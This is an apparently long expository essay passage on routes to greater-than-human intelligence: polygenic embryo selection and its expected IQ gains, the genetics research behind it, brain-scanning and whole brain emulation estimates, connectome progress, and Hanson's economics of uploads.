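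There was very little evidence for Specialization. Yudkowsky's main example was himself. He had done extremely well on a college entrance test at age eleven, and he believed that a single neurological abnormality explained both his talents and his lack of mental energy. In the revised version, he admitted that he had misjudged how rare his score was, because he had forgotten he had skipped a grade, and that he had described most of his symptoms only after inventing the theory that explained them.

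The law's derivation is stronger than its application, but the derivation assumes that natural selection had enough time and that the conditions it worked under still hold.

### Why evolution has not already done it

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turned the same reasoning into a test for proposed enhancements. For each one, they asked why people had not already evolved to be that way. Yudkowsky's law predicts a hidden drawback. Bostrom and Sandberg wanted the person proposing the change to identify that drawback or explain why evolution could not make the change at all.

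One acceptable answer is that conditions have changed. The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and in newborns about 60 per cent. For people who often went hungry, the energy demands of a more active brain might have outweighed its benefits, but most people in rich countries can easily get the extra calories. The birth canal also limited the size of a baby's head, and cesarean sections have partly removed that limit. A treatment that moderately increased brain growth before birth would therefore pass the test.

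Another answer is that the traits people value are not always the ones evolution selects for. A drug that made people more compassionate might have harmed our ancestors by leading them to spare their enemies, but that may be why we would want it today. Finally, evolution may have been unable to make the change. It cannot build silicon chips, and it can get stuck where every small step makes things worse even though a large step would help.

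Some beneficial mutations may also not have had time to spread. Bostrom and Sandberg calculated how long a mutation takes to spread from 0.01 per cent of a population to half of it. It takes 92 generations, or about 2,300 years, with a 10 per cent advantage in fitness, and 9,200 generations, or about 230,000 years, with a 0.1 per cent advantage. This is why the word "major" matters in Algernon's Law. A mutation with a large net benefit would have spread long ago, but many slightly beneficial ones could still be rare.

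Passing the test removes one reason to expect an enhancement to fail, but it does not show that the enhancement works. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) updated the argument and suggested that fairly small genetic changes might greatly improve mathematical and reading ability, since evolution had hardly selected for either. These changes might leave less brain tissue for smell or navigation. They were more cautious about stimulants such as caffeine and modafinil. Sleep does more than save energy, and nobody fully understands its other functions, so people who sleep less may be giving up something important.

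Later experiments with stimulants justified low expectations. In 2020, Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled trials in healthy adults and found average cognitive improvements of about 0.2 standard deviations with methylphenidate (Ritalin) and 0.1 with modafinil. In 2023, Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 people a stimulant or a placebo before they tried to fit the most valuable set of items into a knapsack of limited capacity. On the drugs, people tried harder and spent longer on the problems, but the quality of their effort fell. Drugs like these help tired people stay awake and may make dull work easier, but nothing suggests that they could raise anyone's intelligence beyond the human range.

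### The genetics of the late 1990s

Genes looked more promising. In 1999, Joe Tsien and colleagues at Princeton reported that mice given extra copies of a single gene, NR2B, were better at learning. The gene codes for part of the NMDA receptor, which helps brain cells detect when two events happen together. *Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice* explains that the receptor opens only if a chemical signal arrives while the receiving cell is already electrically active. Calcium then flows in and starts the changes that strengthen the connection between the cells. Receptors with more NR2B stay open longer, as they do in young animals, so the cell has more time to link the two events.

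The engineered mice, which the press called "Doogie" mice after the teenage doctor in a television series, did better than ordinary mice on several tests of learning and memory. The researchers concluded that genetically enhancing intelligence and memory in mammals was feasible. Wang, Cui and colleagues later repeated the approach in rats (*Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation but Not CA1 Long-Term Depression*, 2009).

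One simple change made the mice learn better, but this may not be a counterexample to Algernon's Law. The mice lived in cages with plentiful food and no predators, so the experiments could not show whether the change would have helped in the wild. In 2001, another group reported that the same mice reacted more strongly to persistent pain, which may be the kind of cost that the law predicts. Better memory in mice is also weak evidence that a similar change would improve reasoning in people.

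In people, researchers looked for "candidate genes", individual genes they suspected of affecting a trait. In 1998, the behavioral geneticist Robert Plomin and his colleagues announced one for intelligence in *A Quantitative Trait Locus Associated With Cognitive Ability in Children*. They compared 51 children with an average IQ of 136 and 51 with an average of 103. One variant of a gene called IGF2R made up 30.3 per cent of the copies in the first group and 15.6 per cent in the second. They repeated the comparison with 50 new controls and 52 children whose estimated IQs were all above 160, and the figures were 34.0 per cent in the high-IQ group and 16.9 per cent in the controls.

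Despite this apparent confirmation, Plomin's group reported in 2002 that the association had not replicated when they tested more children. With about fifty children in each group, chance can produce large differences, and a study can reliably detect only very large effects.

### The UCLA symposium

In March 1998, Gregory Stock, who had written *Metaman*, and his colleague John Campbell held a public symposium at the University of California, Los Angeles, on germline engineering, meaning genetic changes that are present from conception and that descendants can inherit. Their *Engineering the Human Germline Symposium announcement* reached the Extropians' mailing list. Nearly a thousand people came to hear James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, and other prominent scientists. The Center for Genetics and Society, which is critical of germline engineering, wrote in *Engineering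 the Human Germline* that Stock wanted to make the practice "acceptable" to the public.

In *The Prospects for Human Germline Engineering*, an article for the magazine Telepolis, Stock expected doctors to leave an embryo's existing chromosomes alone and add an artificial one, with docking sites for sets of tested genes. He thought a safe artificial chromosome, tested in mice and primates, would probably exist within a decade. Other participants expected the first clinical trials to be at least one to two decades away, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Germline Gene Therapy Contemplated*. When Stock asked the audience whether they would add a safe chromosome that gave their child ten or twenty more years of life, about two thirds said yes.

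The artificial chromosome was never used in human embryos. Stock doubted that doctors would often edit an embryo's existing genes, because it would usually be simpler to test several embryos and implant one that already had the right version. He was right on this point, and screening came before editing.

### From candidate genes to polygenic scores

Twin, family and adoption studies usually attribute 50 to 70 per cent of the variation in general cognitive ability to genetic differences. *Results of a "GWAS Plus"* describes the ability as "massively polygenic", meaning that a very large number of variants each contribute a tiny amount. The search for candidate genes failed because no single variant has an effect large enough to detect in a group of fifty children.

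Researchers therefore turned to genome-wide association studies, in which they test hundreds of thousands of common genetic variants in a very large number of people for a statistical association with the trait. Because they run so many tests, they accept an association only if it would be extremely unlikely to arise by chance. By 2022, one such study of about three million people had identified nearly 4,000 variants associated with how long people stay in education.

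A polygenic score turns these associations into a prediction. To calculate it, a program multiplies the number of copies of each variant a person carries (zero, one or two) by the variant's estimated effect, then adds up the results. The score can be useful even if no one knows what the variants do. Many of them have no effect themselves but lie close on the chromosome to variants that do, and people usually inherit neighboring variants together.

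Genetic scores can also avoid the limit described by Algernon's Law, which is only that simple major improvements have drawbacks. The scores rank combinations of small differences that people already carry.

### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilization (IVF) often produces several embryos, and a clinic can compute a score for each. If the parents then implant the one with the highest score for intelligence, the expected gain over a random choice is about

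gain = E(n) × 15 × √(R²/2)

Choosing the embryo with the highest polygenic score for IQ, rather than one at random, gives an expected gain of E(n) × 15 × √(R²/2) IQ points. In this formula, n is the number of embryos, and E(n) is the average value of the highest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts. R² is divided by two because siblings resemble one another genetically, so the score's variance among them is only half that in the whole population.

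For ten embryos E(n) is 1.54. A score that predicts 5 per cent of the variation therefore gives 1.54 × 15 × √0.025, or about 3.7 points. The table shows the result for other numbers:

| Embryos | E(n) | R² = 5% | R² = 14% | R² = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 points | 2.2 points | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.8 points | 4.6 points | 8.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.7 points | 6.1 points | 11.5 points |
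| 20 | 1.87 | 4.4 points | 7.4 points | 14.0 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.9 points | 10.0 points | 18.8 points |

Screening more embryos brings rapidly diminishing returns, so a more accurate polygenic score helps more than additional embryos do. Ehud Karavani and colleagues reached the same conclusion in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019). Using simulated embryos and the polygenic scores available at the time, they estimated a gain of about 2.5 IQ points. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* explains that they assumed five embryos, a typical number for one IVF cycle.

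The gain is smaller still if a score predicts differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers. Some of its accuracy among strangers comes from reflecting their ancestry or the kind of home that their parents' genes helped to create, both of which siblings share. If a score predicts 10 per cent of the variation among unrelated people, the formula gives a gain of 5.2 points from choosing among ten embryos. If the variants' effects are only 70 per cent as large between siblings, the gain shrinks in proportion, to 3.6 points.

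In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev put the accuracy of existing polygenic scores for IQ at 4.9 per cent. He took 14 per cent as the limit within families for a perfect score based on common variants, which makes the middle columns of the table more realistic than the last. He noted that the resulting gain of six points is smaller than the average eight-point difference between one person's results on two tests taken a month apart.

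Parents would therefore be unlikely to notice the gain in their own child, though it could matter across a population. If everyone gained six points, the share of people with an IQ above 145 would rise from about 0.13 to 0.47 per cent. That would more than triple the number of very capable scientists, though not necessarily produce any smarter than the best alive today.

An average gain also doesn't guarantee a gain for any one family. Karavani and colleagues checked 28 large families whose children had grown up. The child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only seven of them, and in five was shorter than the family's average, according to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*. Scores for intelligence are much less accurate than those for height.

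### Repeated selection in the laboratory

A larger effect would require several rounds of selection. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described how this might work without waiting for anyone to grow up:

1. Produce a set of embryos and choose those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into sperm and eggs.
3. Combine the sperm and eggs to make new embryos, and repeat.

He assumed a very accurate score, equivalent to the last column of the table. Choosing the best of ten embryos in each round might then raise IQ by as much as 65 points after five rounds and 130 after ten. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen also judged germline methods the most promising in his 2024 survey of ways to make people much more intelligent. He hopes such people could help with the risks of AI.

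Several steps remain unproven. Researchers in Japan have bred healthy mice from eggs that they grew from stem cells, but human cells have proved much harder to work with. Cells also accumulate mutations in the laboratory and can lose the chemical marks that determine which parent's copy of a gene an embryo uses. The scores may also fail, because researchers calibrate them on people within the normal range, and because the link between a marker and the variant that affects the trait weakens each time chromosomes recombine.

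Selective breeding can take farm animals far beyond their original range. On the same feed, a commercial chicken strain from 2005 weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks as one from 1957, though birds bred for rapid growth often have weak legs and failing hearts. Algernon's Law gives little reason to expect harm from a gain of three IQ points. But after ten rounds of selection, the children would have combinations of genetic variants that had never been through natural selection, and serious side effects would be much more likely.

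### Companies and laws

Genomic Prediction, co-founded by the physicist Stephen Hsu, announced in 2019 that it had screened human embryos for polygenic traits, according to Biopolitical Times' *Polygenic Traits, Human Embryos, and Eugenic Dreams*. It sold risk scores for diseases. Companies began to sell predictions of intelligence a few years later. In 2024, the Guardian reported that Heliospect Genomics promised that choosing among ten embryos would yield an average gain of more than six IQ points. By the formula, this requires a score that predicts about 14 per cent of the variation, which is Gusev's ceiling. In 2025, Nucleus Genomics launched an embryo service that included predictions of intelligence for about $6,000, while Herasight charged up to $50,000.

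Other start-ups want to edit embryos. Preventive announced in October 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to study whether editing could safely prevent inherited disease. Manhattan Genomics also intends to correct disease genes, while Bootstrap Bio has shown interest in enhancement.

Editing for intelligence would be much harder than selecting for it. Common variants typically change IQ by only a fraction of a point, so a large gain would require hundreds of edits. Editors would also have to know which variants cause differences in intelligence, because changing a marker that only lies near a causal variant does nothing. Cutting DNA in embryos also sometimes destroys large parts of a chromosome.

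The law generally restricts editing embryos more than screening them. Embryo screening is legal in the United States, and no federal rule prevents companies from selling intelligence scores for embryos. British clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions that the regulator has approved, but in 2025 some couples obtained their embryos' genetic data and sent it to an American company for ranking. A survey of 96 countries published in 2020 found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In the United States, Congress has used the Food and Drug Administration's budget since 2015 to stop the agency from considering applications to try it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

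### Objections and replies

Professional societies have warned that polygenic embryo screening is not ready for clinics, as *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* notes. According to *Foretelling the Future*, a review of the field, most of the evidence comes from models rather than children. Supporters reply that studies of adult siblings are a good substitute, since siblings are in effect unselected embryos. That supports the predictions for people like those in the studies, but *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* points out that scores transfer poorly to other populations, and most people studied so far have European ancestry.

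Side effects are harder to rule out. Carmi Lab warns that the variants associated with higher IQ are also associated with a greater risk of autism and anorexia. Parents could screen for these as well, but each additional criterion reduces the gain from the others. Gusev describes a more puzzling result from one large British study, in which variants that raised children's own scores tended to have the opposite association when only the parents carried them. He concludes that researchers don't yet understand what they are measuring, not that the genes reverse their effect.

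Defenders also argue that the average gain is the wrong measure, because parents may care most about avoiding a rare but terrible outcome, just as people insure their houses against an unlikely fire. This argument works better for disease than for intelligence. *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* (Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues, 2021) found that discarding only the embryos at highest risk achieves little, but choosing the one at lowest risk can considerably reduce the chance of some diseases. A person either gets cancer or does not, so a small change in risk can prevent the whole disease. Intelligence has no such threshold, so a child who scores 71 instead of 69 may avoid a diagnosis but will have almost the same difficulties.

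The main ethical objections are that screening revives eugenics, gives the children of rich parents a further advantage and changes what it means to be a parent. Supporters answer that twentieth-century eugenicists used state coercion, whereas parents who use screening choose it for themselves. Voluntary choice removes the coercion but not the inequality, and widespread use could put pressure on parents who would rather not take part. Falling prices would help, but every family would still need IVF, which is expensive and physically demanding.

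Children also cannot consent to changes in their genes. In 1998, Stock proposed that doctors could address this by adding genes that stay inactive until the recipient, as an adult, takes a drug to switch them on. That might work for a gene that fights cancer in middle age, but not for genes that shape a growing brain, which have most of their effect before the child is old enough to decide.

### Waiting for the children

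Genetic selection is slower than drugs, which affect adults within hours, because it starts with an embryo. Stock thought that at least a generation would pass between the first safe procedure and its wide use. Twenty years after the first IVF birth, only about one American baby in 400 was conceived that way, rising to about one in 40 by 2023. Stock also expected that enhanced people would choose not to pass on their artificial chromosomes to their children, because much better ones would be available twenty or thirty years after their parents had chosen theirs.

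A child whose parents choose an embryo in late 2026 will be born in 2027 and might finish a doctorate in 2055. With laboratory-grown sperm and eggs, clinics could fit ten rounds of selection into a few years, but the resulting child would still have to grow up. Even if clinics had offered perfect embryo selection when Vinge gave his talk in 1993, the first children would be about 32 in 2026 and would only be starting to work on the next improvement.

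## Mind uploading and the scanning of brains

Uploading would avoid the wait for children to grow up, because it would start with an adult who already has an education and a profession. The difficulty is getting the mind out of the brain. By 1990, Moravec had described an operation that might do it, and Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox, had calculated what it would take to map a whole human brain.

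### Moravec's operation

Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from his book *Mind Children* (1988), imagined a patient lying awake beside a robot surgeon and a computer that lacks only a program to run. The operation has six steps, and each depends on an assumption:

1. The surgeon lays a hand full of microscopic instruments on the exposed brain. Magnetic resonance maps the chemistry of the top few millimeters, while antennas pick up the pulses passing among the neurons. This assumes that instruments can distinguish every relevant cell and connection in living tissue.
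2. The surgeon writes a program that models this layer. Moravec assumed a "comprehensive understanding of human neural architecture", so that measurements of tissue are enough to predict its behavior.
3. The program receives the same inputs as the tissue, and the surgeon adjusts it until its outputs match almost perfectly. This assumes that a short comparison covers whatever the layer may do later.
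4. The patient presses a button, and electrodes replace the layer's signals with the program's. The patient should feel no difference. This assumes that the electrodes can reach every place to which the layer sends signals, and that the patient would notice a fault.
5. The surgeon connects the simulation permanently and removes the layer. This assumes that the remaining tissue survives and that the computer keeps pace with it.
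6. The hand sinks deeper and repeats the process until the skull is empty. The surgeon then disconnects the old body, which dies, and connects the computer to a new one. This assumes that small errors do not build up from layer to layer.

The comparison in the third step is a safeguard, because a badly wrong model would soon produce the wrong signals. But tissue that holds memories of the patient's school may be inactive throughout the operation, and a few minutes of signals reveal little about how a layer changes as the patient learns. The button is weaker evidence, because a patient who feels no difference may still have lost something. Some people who go blind after damage to the visual cortex, for example, insist that they can see.

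In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec gave another version, in which the surgeon replaces clumps of about 100 neurons and uses tiny relays to switch between each clump and its simulation. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so at one clump a second the operation would last 27 years unless the surgeon worked on many clumps at once.

Moravec suggested gentler methods for people who are squeamish. A computer could be connected to a cable between the two halves of the brain, learn to take part in their communication and gradually take over as the brain aged. Or a person could wear a computer for most of a lifetime while it learned to imitate them.

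The wearable mimic might fool the person's friends without containing anything like the person's mind. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a simulation as a model that only reproduces a system's outputs, and an emulation as one that produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary is asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out. It would probably invent an answer, while an emulation of the person would either remember the event or report that it could not.

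### Merkle's estimate

A dead brain is easier to scan than a living one because it holds still and does not have to be kept intact. In *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures*, Merkle (1989) proposed cutting a brain into slices and photographing them with electron microscopes. Magnetic resonance, which Moravec had chosen, had so far reached a resolution of about 10 microns (thousandths of a millimeter), too coarse to show the thinnest nerve fibers, which are only a tenth of a micron wide.

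Merkle based the resolution on those fibers. In a slice with stained membranes, a fiber appears as a small circle, which software can reliably make out if the line is a tenth as thick as the circle is wide. Merkle therefore chose 0.01 micron, or 10 nanometers. At that resolution, a brain of 1,350 cubic centimeters contains 1.3 × 10²¹ points.

The raw images would take up about 10²² bits, more than Merkle expected anyone to store within twenty years. So software would have to trace the neurons as the images arrived and keep only a "stick figure" of each neuron, with its branches, type and synapses. Merkle allowed 100 bits for each of 10¹⁵ synapses, or 10¹⁷ bits in all. Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, thought less than a hundredth of that would be enough.

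Merkle's plan called for 70,000 slices, each a micron thick, and 1,000 microscopes running for three years. The microscopes would view each spot from some 300 angles so that computers could reconstruct the interior of the slice, as in a medical CT scan. Each microscope would have 2.4 thousandths of a second to view a field a tenth of a millimeter across. The microscopes would cost half a billion dollars. Computing would have cost $340 billion at the prices of the day, but Merkle expected that price to fall a hundredfold each decade, to $34 million after twenty years. He concluded that the project would cost less than $1 billion within ten to twenty years. His figures support only the later date, since computing alone would still have cost $3.4 billion in 1999.

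He listed twenty of the estimate's assumptions in an appendix. For example, he assumed slices of 14 by 18 centimeters, when the largest anyone had made were 12 by 16 millimeters. Nobody had software that could trace neurons without human help either.

Merkle also worked on a more distant method that relied on nanotechnology, machines built to molecular precision. His "Molecular Repair of the Brain", first published in 1989 and revised for the magazine *Cryonics* in 1994, concerned people frozen after legal death. It argued that the known laws of physics and chemistry might allow medicine in the late 21st or the 22nd century to repair the damage that freezing does. Such machines might also record a brain in far more detail than a microscope can. A brain has more than 10²⁶ atoms, so even one bit per atom would take 10,000 times as much storage as Merkle's images. His *Revival of Alcor Patients*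 (2018) listed emulation as one of three ways to revive the frozen, along with repairing the tissue in place and scanning it in order to restore it.

Slicing needs the least new technology of these methods. Gradual replacement appeals more to patients, who stay awake throughout. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec imagined it as ordinary medicine, with electronics replacing failing brain tissue bit by bit. But it requires the surgeon to read and imitate living tissue in real time, which slicing avoids.

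Patients care about the method of uploading because they want to survive it. If a scanner destroys the brain and a computer then runs the copy, the patient may have died and left behind someone with the same memories. Moravec called this view "body identity" and argued instead for "pattern identity", the view that a person is the process in the brain, whatever carries it out. On this view, two fresh copies of a person are still one person, just as a message printed in many books is still one message, but they become two people as their experiences diverge. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) distinguished gradual replacement from scanning and loading, and thought gradual replacement more likely to preserve the person. The dispute affects who would volunteer and matters to anyone who hopes to become superintelligent in person. It matters less for comparing routes to the singularity, because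 a copy that thinks and works as the patient did could design the next technology whether or not it is the same person.

### How much detail an emulation needs

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom replaced the single estimate with a scale. Their roadmap, published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used the term "whole brain emulation" and asked at what level of detail a model could stop. It relied on an assumption called scale separation, that below some level the details affect behavior only through a few summary quantities. Engineers can predict what a computer program will do without tracking the atoms in the chip, for example. If brains have such a level, an emulation can ignore everything beneath it. The roadmap estimated the computing needs for several candidates:

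| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) | Year a $1 million computer could run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron populations | Average activity of groups of cells | 10¹⁵ | 10² | 2008 |
| Spiking network | Each neuron's firing and each synapse's state | 10¹⁸ | 10⁴ | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10²² | 10⁴ | 2033 |
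| Metabolome | Also concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ | 2044 |
| Proteome | Also protein levels and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ | 2048 |
| Protein complexes | Also the states of groups of proteins | 10²⁷ | 10⁸ | 2052 |
| Location of complexes | Also where in the cell they are | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ | 2063 |
| Single molecules | Random behavior of each molecule | 10⁴³ | 10¹⁴ | 2111 |

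Most participants in the workshop behind the roadmap expected that emulating a brain would require a level of detail somewhere between the spiking network and the metabolome. Emulating the metabolome would take ten million times as much computing power, which put it 25 years later on the roadmap's schedule, so uncertainty about biology mattered far more than uncertainty about chips.

Moravec's estimate was much lower than any of these. In *After Life*, he calculated that computer-vision programs would need a billion instructions per second to match the retina, and multiplied by 10,000 to get 10 trillion for the whole brain. That is a hundred-thousandth of the figure for a spiking network. The two estimates are compatible, because an efficient program can do the same job as a tissue with far less computing than a model of the tissue needs. But writing such a program requires knowing what the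 tissue does, and emulation is attractive mainly because it avoids that requirement.

At the simpler levels, hardware is no longer the main obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain needs about 10¹⁴ operations per second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single graphics chip of 2025 was fast enough but held only 288 gigabytes, so moving data between chips has become the bottleneck. Scaling the same figures per neuron to the human brain's 86 billion neurons gives at most about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, a little below the roadmap's figure for a spiking network.

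### What a map of the wiring leaves out

Critics doubt that even the sharpest scan contains enough information for mind uploading. An electron microscope shows membranes and synapses but reveals little about which transmitters a neuron releases, which receptors it has or how its ion channels are distributed. Neurons also communicate without synapses. The roundworm *C. elegans* has more than 300 neuropeptides, signaling molecules that can drift to cells with no direct connection to the sender. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded which others responded. They measured 23,433 pairs and found that signals often took paths that the wiring diagram did not predict.

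Merkle foresaw part of this problem. He noted that excitatory and inhibitory synapses in the cortex look different under the microscope, and that synapses in trained sea snails look different from those in untrained ones. Where appearance was not enough, he proposed stains that attach to particular molecules. Expansion microscopy has since made this more practical. Researchers swell the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve its synapses, and they can label proteins in the same sample. A scan could therefore probably include much of the missing chemistry, but it would cost more, and nobody yet knows which molecules to label.

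Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, raise a similar difficulty. They clear away transmitters and influence synapses, but most models omit them. If they matter, an emulation could include them. They are about as numerous as neurons and mostly act more slowly, so including them should require less extra computation than simulating the brain at the next level of detail.

Learning is harder to recover, because a scan records every synapse at one moment but not how each will change with experience. An emulation with the right synapses and the wrong rules for changing them might recognize its family but be unable to remember their visit afterward. Supporters can answer that the rules probably depend on the type of synapse rather than the individual person, so researchers could work them out in animals and apply them to a human scan. That is reasonable, but it will require long recordings, and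 the longest so far cover at most a hundredth of an animal's lifespan.

The most difficult objection is that even a complete wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly and how fast each cell responds, and recordings of activity may not reveal this either. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated about 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit that controls a crustacean's stomach. Very different combinations of settings produced almost the same rhythm. A model can therefore match everything researchers record and still behave differently in new conditions, which is also a problem for the third step of Moravec's operation.

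A scan of a dead brain also misses the activity under way at death. This loss is probably tolerable. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain shows no electrical activity, and the patients wake with their memories. Long-term memory must therefore depend on lasting structure, though this does not show that anyone can read that structure.

The best evidence that wiring alone can predict much of what a brain does comes from the fruit fly. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues modeled the fly's whole brain using only the connections and the probable transmitter of each neuron. Every model neuron followed the same simple rule, adding up its inputs and firing at a threshold. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones flies need to start feeding. However, the behaviors tested, feeding and grooming,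 are fairly direct responses, and the model does not learn.

### From the worm to the mouse

A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. John White and colleagues published the first one, of the worm C. elegans, in 1986 after about 15 years of work. Their computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory, was too weak for the task, so they traced the neurons on printed photographs with colored pens. They combined sections from several animals and found about 5,000 chemical synapses.

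The next adult brain to be mapped was a female fly's. Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues published its connectome in 2024, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software detected the synapses, and people checked only a small fraction of the neurons. The sample is a thousand times the size of the cube that Merkle set as a goal for the 1990s.

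Maps are now well ahead of recordings of living brains:

| Animal | Neurons | Synapse-level map by late 2025 | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Complete, with about ten further datasets | About half |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete for both sexes | Tens of thousands |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking under way | About 80% of the brain |
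| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimeter (0.2%) | About 1 million, in the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | About 1 cubic millimeter, with 104 neurons fully checked | Small areas, in hospital patients |

The recordings are also slow. Most of the large ones track calcium, which rises after a neuron fires, and take between one and thirty readings a second, too few to distinguish separate spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect the gap to persist, because a microscopist can spend years on dead tissue, while a recording must capture activity as it happens in a living animal without harming it. They recommend learning how function follows from structure in worms, flies and fish, where researchers can measure both, and then applying the result to maps of larger brains. Emulating a person would probably depend on inferring function from structure in this way.

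### Scaling up a cubic millimeter

A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimeters. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, on mapping a whole mouse brain. Imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years. If costs rise in proportion to volume, the figures for a human brain are:

| | 1 cubic millimeter | Mouse brain (500) | Human brain (1.2 million) |
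|---|---|---|---|
| Raw images at 10 nanometers | 2 petabytes | 1 exabyte | 2.4 zettabytes |
| Microscope time | 0.2 years | 100 years | 240,000 years |
| Imaging cost | $0.4–0.6 million | $200–300 million | $480–720 billion |
| Human checking | $14–42 million | $7–21 billion | $17–50 trillion |

(A zettabyte is a thousand exabytes, or a million petabytes.)

Merkle's estimate of the data volume has held up well, because researchers still assume a resolution of about 10 nanometers, but his estimate of microscope speed has not. At the Wellcome pace, his 1,000 instruments would need 240 years instead of three.

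Checking the neuron tracings is the largest cost and the one falling fastest. AI now makes about a tenth as many of the main kinds of tracing error as earlier software did, and Zanichelli and colleagues think this brings the cost of checking down to roughly that of imaging. They estimate that the total cost per neuron was $16,500 for the original worm and about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. A human brain would cost $8.6 trillion at $100 per neuron. The price would have to fall to about one cent per neuron to meet Merkle's budget.

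### What no emulation has done

The worm is an awkward case for supporters, because its connectome has been available for forty years and nobody has used it to simulate a complete working animal. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, can make a simulated worm crawl, but it has not reproduced the way real worms follow chemicals, seek a preferred temperature or learn. BAAIWorm, a Chinese model from 2024, adds basic sensing and a realistic zigzag path. An essay on the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 argues that the data have only recently become good enough, and adds that in 2005 "there wasn't even a single computational model of a worm". That is an overstatement, since Ernst Niebur and Paul Erdös had modeled the worm's crawling in 1991, but nobody in 2005 could record much of the worm's nervous system at work.

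Large simulations are poor evidence of progress. The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain, and the European Union's Human Brain Project took up related goals in 2013 with about €1 billion over ten years. Both projects produced useful tools and data but missed several of their aims. Other groups have since run networks of nearly human size on clusters of graphics chips. The neurons in these networks are simplified and the wiring isn't copied from any person's brain, so the simulations test the computers more than the theory of the brain.

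*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that emulation has clearer milestones than AI, such as scanning resolution and simulation speed. These milestones are easy to measure, but they don't cover the step of deriving function from structure, for which the field has no agreed test. Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing models on ten features, including learning and chemical signaling, and found none that did well on all of them. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* expects a human emulation to take a few more decades. Hanson's scenario of an upload economy requires uploads to come before advanced AI, which this timeline makes doubtful.

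The most relevant test for uploading is to train an animal, scan its nervous system and run the emulation to see whether it remembers the training. Nobody has passed this test, even with a worm. Worms can learn to associate a smell with food, so a small brain would be enough, but researchers would need a way to read an individual's memories from dead tissue. Every form of uploading by slicing depends on that ability.

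## Hanson's scenario in which uploads come before AI

A working upload could hold a job, and anyone with spare hardware could copy it. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, an article for *Extropy*, worked out what this would do to wages, population and human values. He started from three assumptions:

1. AI software is hard. Designing intelligence from scratch may be one of the hardest tasks people ever attempt. This was Hanson's impression after nine years of AI research, and he acknowledged that many AI researchers disagreed.
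2. Computers reach roughly the power of the brain before anyone knows how to program them with human-level intelligence.
3. Researchers learn to model small units of the brain, such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells, while they still don't understand how the brain as a whole is organized.

Hanson compared uploading to "porting" software. Programmers can move a program to a new kind of computer without knowing how it works, as long as they understand the language it is written in. For an upload, a brain scan would supply the program, and models of the brain's small units would supply the language. The result should behave like the original person, though Hanson did not try to settle whether it would feel anything.

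The assumption about AI also supports the scenario's economic argument. If machines cannot replace human minds, skilled labor stays valuable, and anyone who can manufacture it will make a lot of money. Hanson thought uploads with only crude fingers and eyes could earn a living by writing novels or doing mathematics.

### When a copy pays for itself

Hanson imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer and has no particular wish for more people like herself. Somebody offers to pay for a copy. The original would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start from scratch. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on what it could earn. The copy could even borrow the price of its own brain and body. In symbols, it is worth making if

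w ≥ u + d + m

where w is the yearly wage, u is the cost of energy and upkeep, d is the yearly payment on the loan, and m is whatever else the copy needs to find life worth living.

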